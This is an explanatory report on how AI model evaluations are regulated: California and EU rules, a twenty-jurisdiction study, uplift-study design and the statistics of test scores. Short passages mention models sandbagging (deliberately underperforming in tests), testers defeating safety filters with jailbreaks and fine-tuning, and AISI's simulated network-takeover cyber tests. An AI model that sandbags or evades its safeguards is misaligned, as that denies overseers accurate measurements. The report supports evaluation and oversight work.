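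California approved two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI model or system. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, according to the text on GovBuddy, an online legislation tracker (*SB 813*, 2026). Once designated, they must report on their methods to the agency and the legislature every year, which could give California a useful record of how professional evaluators work.

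Under section 8898.4 of the same law, nobody has to engage such an organisation to develop or deploy a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme voluntary. A developer might still want an assessment in case someone sues it, because the law makes an audit under one of the scheme's standards relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI.

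AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must avoid interests that would impair their independence and sign a statement that they followed the law. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some requirements.

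Illinois requires developers to have their compliance checked by outsiders, while California encourages outside assessment of the models. None of the three states requires developers to let outsiders test their models. The dates also don't line up well, since the first Illinois audits can begin a year before California's registry has to exist.

### The federal government

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Federal bodies address evaluation in guidance instead, and El Filali and Bedar find that they are also reluctant to define an adequate test. In its framework for managing AI risks, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, but does not say how much evaluation is enough. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on using AI in regulatory decisions ties a model's credibility to its context of use and sets no fixed performance threshold.

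*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. CSIS still sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois requires similar measures, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, which competes with other proposals. None of them binds developers unless Congress passes it.

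A federal law could also replace some of the state duties. The Illinois act lets developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The accord would presumably not qualify, because it can't bind a company that decides to leave.

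### Twenty other jurisdictions

Developers build most of the leading AI models in the United States and China, so other governments mostly have to regulate models from abroad. Schwab and colleagues, most of them at the research programme Arcadia Impact, studied how nineteen countries and the European Union do so. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute books and regulators' guidance between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. They copied out every relevant provision and recorded who bore the duty, what it covered and whether it was binding. They also recorded when a complete search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

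They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. They counted a provision only if it directed somebody to measure or check a specified thing. Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and four of those require somebody to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act on AI, apply to the company that built the model. The other two concern the AI Office's own checks on certain systems before sale, and audits of AI used by Brazilian courts.

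The Korean provision is weaker than this count suggests. Under Article 30 as enacted, companies that provide high-impact AI must endeavour to have it verified or certified in advance. A company that tried and gave up could say it had complied. In the study's abstract, the researchers state that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in the chapter on evaluation they count Korea as one that does. None of them read Korean well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation with further checks. The abstract seems more accurate if a duty means something a regulator could enforce.

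Korea imposes firmer duties to assess and manage risks, and these apply to developers as well as to companies that deploy AI. Like the EU's rules, Korea's can cover a model because of its capabilities or because officials designate it. The Korean act refers to risks in general and to areas such as public health, critical infrastructure and financial stability, but Schwab and colleagues note that it names no catastrophic danger such as biological weapons or loss of control. A developer can therefore meet Korea's duty to assess risk without running the kind of test that Article 55 requires.

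The figure of six in 136 needs some care because the researchers made one record for each section of a document. A long guidance paper could therefore produce a dozen provisions, while Article 55(1)(a) produced one. New South Wales alone accounts for thirteen of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. The totals show where governments have written a lot about testing, but are a poor measure of how strict they are. The researchers also acknowledge that they built their categories partly from the AI Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU covers them best. Neither problem affects the finding that binding duties on model developers are very rare, which anyone can check by reading the six binding provisions.

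The provisions are also vague about what a model has to achieve. The great majority of texts name a method without a benchmark, a threshold or a definition of failure. China, which the study leaves out, has a numerical test standard for generative AI. Safety testing is the most common method, with 21 provisions, while uplift studies appear only twice, in the EU's Code of Practice and in a British document on how the government tests models. Ninety provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment. These counts overlap because some texts offer both.

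Several governments do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute runs red teaming and uplift studies on leading models, but it has no statutory mandate and tests only what companies choose to submit. Singapore and India publish detailed evaluation methods that nobody is obliged to use. In Australia and the United Arab Emirates, any binding force comes from bodies that already had authority for other reasons, such as a central bank's authority over the banks it supervises. New South Wales requires its own agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resistance. This requirement binds the agencies as buyers and affects developers only if they want the contract.

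Counting only binding texts can underestimate the pressure on companies. Japan uses procurement checklists to require conformity assessment and testing from firms that sell generative AI to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japanese guidance may therefore have more effect than a weak statute elsewhere, though the researchers studied texts and did not observe what companies do.

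Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have draft laws that would create binding duties for providers, but none has passed. Chile's bill has been before its legislature since 2024, and the two Chilean experts the researchers consulted did not expect it to advance in its current form.

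## What does a rigorous evaluation look like under the EU Code of Practice?

Most of the detail missing from Article 55 is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), in its chapter on safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the groups that drafted the Code. A company that signs the Code can cite its adherence as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that it complies with the Act.

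The chapter settles two matters that the Act leaves open. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment, including evaluations, before they place a model on the market. They must also look for systemic risks of their own accord and always cover four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

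During development, signatories also run lighter tests at points they choose, for example whenever training computation reaches a certain amount. The Code's standard of rigour applies to the full assessment, not to these lighter tests.

The Code lists question sets, agent tasks, red teaming, uplift studies and several other methods as examples, but doesn't require any of them. The provider must choose methods that suit the model and the risk, and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Its evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which under the Code's glossary means better than best practice. Best practice is whatever providers of such models accept as the best methods at the time, so a provider can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

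### Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility

The evaluations in a full assessment must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts in the glossary.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free from methodological errors that could undermine them. A provider can show this with large enough samples and with measures of statistical significance and power (the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size). It can also rerun the test under different conditions, such as stronger prompts or weaker safeguards, to see whether the result depends on one arbitrary configuration.

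If the test questions were in the training data, the model may remember the answers. Evaluators often put a canary string, a unique piece of text, into their test files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. Human graders can work without knowing which answers came from which group, and the provider can report how often the graders agreed. Staff should also read the transcripts, because the score alone wouldn't show that the model took a shortcut or that a tool crashed.

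External validity means that evaluators have calibrated the test well enough for its results to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider may show it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. This evidence is weaker, because describing a gap doesn't measure it. For example, a provider could record that it used multiple-choice questions although the danger lies in practical laboratory work. That would help readers interpret the score, but it wouldn't make the score a good predictor. Since the definition requires calibration, the AI Office could reasonably reject a test with a large gap even if the provider had described the gap perfectly.

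Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Providers can show this through, for example, peer review, successful repetition by an independent group, or the secure release of data, code and elicitation methods to the AI Office. The glossary mentions technical standards for evaluation only as another way to show reproducibility. This is a rather loose interpretation of Article 55's requirement for "standardised protocols", since two providers could satisfy the Code with entirely different tests if others could repeat them.

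The glossary lists these forms of evidence as examples, introducing them with "may be shown by, e.g." This flexibility makes sense, because calculating statistical power suits an uplift study but is of little use to a red team looking for a single successful attack. It also lets a provider leave out an item on the list and argue that other evidence is enough, so the AI Office has to judge each case separately.

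### Elicitation and safeguards

A model can score low because it is weak or because the testers did not bring out its full abilities. Appendix 3 of the chapter therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risks of underestimating the model and of deception, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test. Besides adjusting the prompts, the harness and the computing time, testers might fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples.

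The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must be at least as good at it as the attackers in the provider's risk scenario. If the scenario involves a criminal group that could fine-tune the model, the testers must be able to fine-tune it too. Their elicitation must also match how people will use the model. A provider that plans to sell its model as a coding agent with web access has to test it with comparable tools. The same applies if the provider knows that similar models are used in a certain way and can't rule out that use for its own.

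The provider writes the risk scenario, so it has some control over how hard its testers must try. A scenario about a lone amateur sets a lower minimum level of effort than one about a well-funded laboratory. The general requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation limits this control, but an official reading a reassuring result should still check the scenario before the statistics.

Safeguards must be tested separately, and more thoroughly the more the provider relies on them. A provider might accept that its model could help somebody make a weapon, but argue that a filter will block the dangerous answers. It must then try hard to defeat the filter, for example with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and with fine-tuning that trains the model not to refuse. It must also consider whether anyone has already bypassed the filter and how likely the filter is to become less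 effective. In its report to the AI Office, the provider compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much would go wrong if the filter failed.

### People, time and computing

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for, so programmers alone would not be enough to test for biological risk. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having designed a published evaluation that is widely used or peer-reviewed, or three years' work in the field.

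The evaluation team needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out) and internal calculations. It also needs relevant information about the training data and earlier test results. It must have enough computing power for long runs and repetitions, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The independent external evaluators whom the Code usually requires must also get adequate resources.

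The Code is most concrete about time, giving at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. Elsewhere the appendix mostly relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". Greater precision is hard to achieve because, according to *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026), regulators have no established method for deciding when it is proportionate to require an evaluation. They may therefore demand too little to protect the public or impose an excessive burden.

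### A worked example: novices in a laboratory

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model would help people without scientific training make a biological weapon, so it runs an uplift study on a harmless laboratory procedure that needs similar skills.

Before the study, the provider describes a risk scenario and defines tiers of risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider might start a tier where the model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points compared with using internet search alone. The Code lets the provider choose that figure but requires a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. With a margin of five points, the provider would treat a measured increase of 15 points as reaching the tier.

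The provider sets out the tiers in its safety framework, which it must finalise at least two weeks before the release and give to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it. The provider may revise the framework later but must record what it changed and why, so the Office would have a record if the provider raised the threshold after seeing a bad result.

The provider then designs the study, deciding who counts as a novice, how many people to recruit, how long they get and what counts as success. It also chooses the comparison group, which can determine whether the result falls above or below the threshold. The provider has good reason to assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise those with more practical experience might end up in the group that uses the model, which would weaken the study's internal validity. The Code requires the provider to report how scores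 compare with human baselines where applicable, but doesn't specify which humans to use.

Elicitation is difficult in an uplift study because the participants write the prompts. A small effect might only mean that they were bad at using the model, whereas a real attacker could practise for months. The provider could train the participants beforehand or give them a harness that experts have prepared, along with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Whatever it chooses, it has to describe how it elicited the model's abilities.

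The provider needs to keep the model and its tools the same for every participant throughout the study. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies about the difficulties they face. The solutions it documents include shared libraries of standard tasks and versioned evaluation software, which would make it easier to tell whether something had changed partway through. Staff should also check the logs, because the study would underestimate how much AI helps if, for instance, people in the comparison group secretly used another chatbot.

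Twenty business days may well be too short for all this. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post on lessons from a randomised trial of AI assistance in biology, one of which was that rigorous long-term studies don't fit commercial release schedules. The post recommends a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to check whether quicker benchmarks are valid. It also describes a lack of talented staff, especially people to run operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost.

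The Code doesn't make uplift studies compulsory, so a provider could test its new model on benchmarks before release and use an uplift trial of an earlier model to infer from the scores how much the new one would help novices. It would then have to justify applying the earlier trial's results to a more capable model.

After the tests, the provider has to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may release the model only if it is. Its report to the AI Office must explain this decision and state the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. The report also covers the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and all results relevant to understanding the risk. A provider that ran five studies and submitted only the most favourable one would therefore break its commitment if the others were relevant. The Code doesn't specifically mention studies that a provider abandons partway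 through, so providers still have some room to choose which results they report.

The provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples from a study with hundreds of participants would show an official what the conversations looked like, but they would be far too few to check the result. The Office can request more, and should do so for a study of this size.

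The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver it up to 15 business days later and submit an interim report in the meantime. The interim report has to justify the release but needn't fully document the tests, so the public could be using the model for three weeks before officials see the full documentation.

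The provider keeps a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. It also records its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods, and the Office can request these records. The provider must update its report if the model gets new tools, or if new evidence shows that the laboratory task was a poor guide to the real danger. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report at least every six months.

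### RAND's suggestions and METR's sample framework

In May 2025, two months before the final Code, the American research institute RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The document compiles practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, drawing on older fields such as psychology, economics and biology. It also makes specific suggestions for uplift studies and benchmarks.

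The Code groups evidence by the quality it supports, while RAND follows the order of the work: design, implementation, execution and documentation. RAND's order is more practical for the laboratory study, because a provider can still fix an unclear description when it writes the report, but can't add a missing comparison group at that stage. RAND presents its practices as suggestions, so a provider that ignores them doesn't break a commitment.

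METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like under the Code. A company could adopt much of it almost word for word, though METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. It is more demanding about elicitation. Developers would run agents until their performance levels off or the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the task, and would check the tasks for errors in the instructions or scoring.

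METR's sample is also much more specific about what evaluators need to know. The developer would tell them whether it had spent at least one full-time week on eliciting the model's abilities in complex agent tasks, and whether any training might have quietly reduced dangerous abilities. It would also disclose signs of sandbagging during training and any reason why the model's written reasoning might be misleading. Several of the developer's researchers would check this information for important omissions. These disclosures are the most useful addition to the Code, because an evaluator could hardly discover most of this information by testing the model.

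The sample is less demanding in other ways. It commits the developer to disclosing the number of observations, whereas the Code's example is having a large enough number. It also leaves out the 20-day guide for evaluations. METR would allow lighter evaluations for models that are no riskier than an existing safe model. The Code's explicit exemptions for such models cover external evaluators, regular updates and publication, but not the provider's own tests.

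METR's suggested biological tier shows how a provider might avoid running a laboratory study for every release. The provider would presume that its model had reached the tier if it matched certain 2025 models on biological benchmarks. The developers of those models had already adopted precautions because they couldn't be confident that the models were below the thresholds the developers had set. Better evidence, such as a laboratory uplift study, could overturn the presumption. Until then, the provider would have to apply the tier's safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for the study.

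### What companies have published

The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security*, a set of indicators from November 2025, compares eight companies' public documents with the Code. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the indicator on elicitation, it found relevant information from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and recorded "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

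Even the three better companies varied in how much they explained. Anthropic said it tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks using a version of its model without the usual refusals, and improved prompts after studying the model's failures. Google DeepMind said it gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reported using custom training, harnesses and prompts "where relevant" (the institute's wording), but didn't say which evaluations used which technique, so readers couldn't tell whether a particular low score followed a serious attempt to raise it.

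These findings concern disclosure, and a company may have done work it didn't publish. The AI Office gets the full report, but the Code requires a public summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of the models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, came out before the Act's duties began in August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers started a year after that, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

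In July 2026 the institute published a newer assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies from A+ to F. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Mistral, the only European company in the index, got an F, as did Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. This grade combines six indicators, so it can't show whether elicitation has improved since November.

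The Future of Life Institute also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A missing threshold is a serious weakness under the Code, because a provider can't show that a model is below a tier without defining that tier in measurable terms.

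Published practice looks weakest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposed, and most met none. These practices are not the Code's, and some of the models may be too small for Article 55 to apply. But the Code's rule that testers must match a realistic attacker is especially demanding for open-weight models, because an attacker can download one and fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests.

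## How precise and repeatable is a test result?

The Code of Practice mentions large enough samples and statistical significance, but doesn't specify how large a sample has to be. The required size depends on how much a score can change while the model stays the same. Another set of questions on the same subject would produce a somewhat different score. So would a second run on the same questions, because language models generate text partly at random. The score also depends on decisions by the evaluator, such as the wording of the prompts, the harness, the computing budget and who or what grades the answers.

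Chance variation shrinks as evaluators add questions and runs, and statisticians have standard formulas for estimating it. The evaluator's decisions, such as the choice of harness and grader, are harder for a law to deal with, because making the test larger doesn't reduce their effect on the result.

### The luck of the questions

A benchmark of 200 questions about failed laboratory experiments is a sample of all the questions somebody could have asked on the subject. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyses benchmarks in this way, much as a pollster treats a sample of voters. If a model answers a proportion *p* of such questions correctly, the variance of one answer, scored 1 or 0, is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

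√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

In about 95% of such tests, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. Evaluators therefore report a 95% interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose a law restricted models that can solve more than 50% of these questions, and a model solved 96 of 200 (48%). The standard error is √(0.48 × 0.52/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 55%, and the model could be on either side of the limit. Narrowing the margin of error from seven points to two would take about 2,400 questions, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

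The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them are about the same experiment, a model that misunderstands it may get all ten wrong. With groups of *m* questions and a correlation *ρ* between answers in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.7, and the interval in the example widens to 36–60%.

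A developer that treats every benchmark question as independent can overstate the precision of its results. Miller, who works at Anthropic, compared the simple formula for the standard error, which makes this assumption, with one that allows for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was nearly twice as large, and on a third benchmark it was only 10% larger.

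Evaluators also need to decide which rate they are estimating. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A law about dangerous abilities needs to use generalized accuracy, since an attacker's problems won't come from the benchmark. Unless the law specified which interval to use, a developer could truthfully quote the narrower one.

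NIST also applied a more elaborate method, generalised linear mixed models, to results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. These statistical models estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. They often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. On one benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a question labelled "expert" is hard for a model.

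### Who bears the uncertainty?

A legislator could write the 50% limit in at least two ways. The law could let a model pass if its score, the point estimate, is below 50%. Or it could require the upper end of the 95% interval to be below 50%. The model that scored 48% passes under the first rule but fails under the second. On a 200-question test, a model must score 43% or less to pass under the second rule.

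The table gives the approximate chance that a model passes, depending on its true rate.

| True rate | Score below 50%, 200 questions | Upper bound below 50%, 200 questions | Upper bound below 50%, 2,400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (within the limit) | 92% | 30% | Over 99% |
| 55% (over the limit) | 8% | Under 0.1% | Practically zero |

If the legal limit applies to the score itself, the public bears much of the risk from the score's uncertainty. A model that really solves 55% of such questions has about an 8% chance of scoring below 50%. With only 50 questions, that chance would be roughly three times as high, so the rule gives the developer of a dangerous model an incentive to run a small test.

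Under the upper-bound rule, the developer bears the uncertainty, because its model may fail even though it is within the limit. But the developer can reduce this risk by paying for a larger test, whereas the public can't do anything about the uncertainty it bears under the first rule. This is a strong argument for the upper-bound rule. The argument is weaker if the regulator keeps the questions secret, since the developer then can't add any, or if experts can't write 2,400 good questions about a narrow danger.

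The opposite rule would require a regulator to show that the lower end of the interval is above the limit before acting, which would take a score of 57% in the 200-question test. This could be a reasonable standard of proof for a large fine, but it would be a poor one for requiring extra safeguards, because it lets through most models slightly over the limit.

The Code's safety margin works somewhat like the upper-bound rule, except that the provider chooses the margin. Near a 50% limit, a five-point margin covers the sampling error only if the test has at least about 385 independent questions, and with only that many it leaves no room for weak elicitation or other errors. A fixed margin makes little sense unless the provider also states the sample size.

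### Differences between runs

Agents work through many steps, and an early random choice can change everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this effect by running six agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. The score of the same set-up varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its runs. Many published claims of progress are based on smaller differences, measured in a single run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which recounts the experiment's power analysis, evaluators need about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

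An average score can be stable even when results on individual tasks are not. In *AgentLens* (2026), researchers ran one coding agent five times on the same 32 test points. The standard deviation of its overall quality score was less than one point out of 100, yet the agent passed 16 of the 32 points in some runs and failed them in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in its first run and 0.10 in its third. If a law covers one especially dangerous task, a steady average over many tasks therefore gives little assurance about how a system will perform on that task.

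Repeated runs make a result more precise, but they can't replace new questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions sampled. Repetition reduces only prediction noise. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. In such a case, repetition alone could not bring the 200-question test's seven-point margin below about four points.

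Setting a model's "temperature" to zero should make it always choose the most likely next word, but this does not remove all the randomness from test results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found standard deviations above 1.5 points even at that setting. One reason, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that the company running the model processes requests in batches, which can affect the output. Miller advises against the setting unless people will use the model that way. A model that is right 60% of the time on a true-or-false question becomes always right, and one that is right 40% of the time becomes always wrong. In his example, this triples the variation between questions.

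Comparing two models takes less data than checking one model against a legal limit. If two models answer the same questions, evaluators can analyse the difference on each question, so the luck of getting an easy or hard set largely cancels out. In one of Miller's examples, this reduces the variance of the comparison by a third. That luck does not cancel out when evaluators compare one model with a fixed limit. A benchmark may therefore be large enough to support a claim about marginal risk, but too small to show that a model scores below 50%.

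### Ten runs on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10.

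Ten runs are too few to confirm this apparent doubling. The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable for such small samples, so statisticians prefer the Wilson interval, which runs from about 11% to 60% for the first version and from about 31% to 83% for the second.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two rates differ, so a direct test is better. Given nine successes in twenty runs, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would split them between the two versions at least as unevenly as three and six. This would happen about 37% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.37), so the runs are weak evidence that the later version is better at this task. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so 40 runs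 could use up to four billion tokens per version.

AISI had other reasons to think the model had improved. The later version completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI also counts the steps completed in each run, which gives more information from a small number of runs than recording only pass or fail. The first version averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model at the time.

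A law that restricted models able to finish the attack more than half the time would have applied to the second version but not the first, even though the results are compatible with both having the same underlying success rate. The uncertainty matters much less if the legal test is whether a model can finish the attack at all. Three successes prove that it can, at least in AISI's undefended network, and an attacker can try more than once. Ten failures would have been much weaker evidence that a model couldn't do it, because a model that rarely succeeds could easily fail ten times in a row.

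### Harness, budget and wording

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games and scores them on how few moves they need compared with people. It doesn't measure anything dangerous, but in September 2026 it showed how much the harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for the same model of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both published on the same day.

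The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives all models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes they write. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The two best scores were achieved at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model reasons. At the maximum level, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

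OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company said the harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. After OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra support its explanation.

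Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they have different uses. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers' models on equal terms. For a dangerous ability, the Adapter would usually be the better guide, because the Code requires elicitation to match how people will use the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and it would be sensible for regulators to do the same. Unlabelled scores are easily misread. The technology news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the other harness. It should have compared the older model's score with Astra's 62.7%.

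The computing budget can have a similar effect. For a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. A regulator would therefore keep the limit to follow a trend, but remove it to find out whether a model was dangerous.

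Ordinary 95% intervals leave out the variation that comes from choices such as the prompt and the grading model, so changing either could move a score outside the interval. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that evaluators report, at best, the variation from repeated sampling at identical settings. The paper cites a re-examination of studies that used language models to label data. A different choice of model or prompt led to a wrong conclusion for 31% of the hypotheses, and somebody acting in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the significant effects. Evaluations of dangerous abilities may be more or less sensitive to these choices, but a developer has the same freedom to pick a favourable configuration.

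Sometimes the settings change without the evaluator's knowledge. The International Network warns that a hosting company may run a model with rounded-off parameters to save memory, or with less room for long inputs, either of which can weaken it. It advises evaluators to try a few questions first and compare the results with published scores. This check would catch a badly damaged model, but probably not a loss of two or three points, which could decide a case near a legal limit.

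### Do the graders agree?

Grading errors can also push a score across a limit. If a grader marks one in ten correct answers as wrong and makes no other errors, a model with a true rate of 55% will score 49.5% on average, just under a 50% limit. Using ten thousand questions would make the score more precise but would not correct this error.

Evaluators look for such problems by having two or more graders mark the same answers. The percentage of matching marks can be misleading because some marks match by chance. Suppose two graders each label 10 of 100 answers as harmful and agree on 86 of the 100. They agree on only 3 of the 17 answers that at least one of them labelled harmful. If they had assigned their labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82 of the 100 answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two graders, divides the agreement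 beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also works with more than two graders, missing marks and ordered rating scales.

Researchers often omit these measures. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share doesn't apply to the whole field. Caban and three AI models classified the papers independently. They agreed well on which measure, if any, a paper reported (alpha of 0.83), but much less on whether it had used a suitable one (0.54). Caban admits that this makes less secure his larger claim that about 80% of the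 papers used no measure, an incomplete one or the wrong one.

In many tests of AI agents, a person or program generates the tasks, an AI model plays the user, and a grader marks the result. Caban proposes that errors compound across these stages, so the validity of the whole test is at most the product of the validity of each stage. If the stages retain 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, the test retains at most 42%. Some of the stages are weak. In one experiment he cites, replacing the AI model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

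The product of the three factors is less useful. Caban presents it as a heuristic that assumes the errors are independent, and he doesn't calculate it for any real benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks he examined use a fixed rule for grading, so there is no second grader to compare, and nobody has published the necessary measurement for the fourth. The factors are also different kinds of quantity, so a regulator couldn't use the product to decide how far to correct a score, even if someone calculated it.

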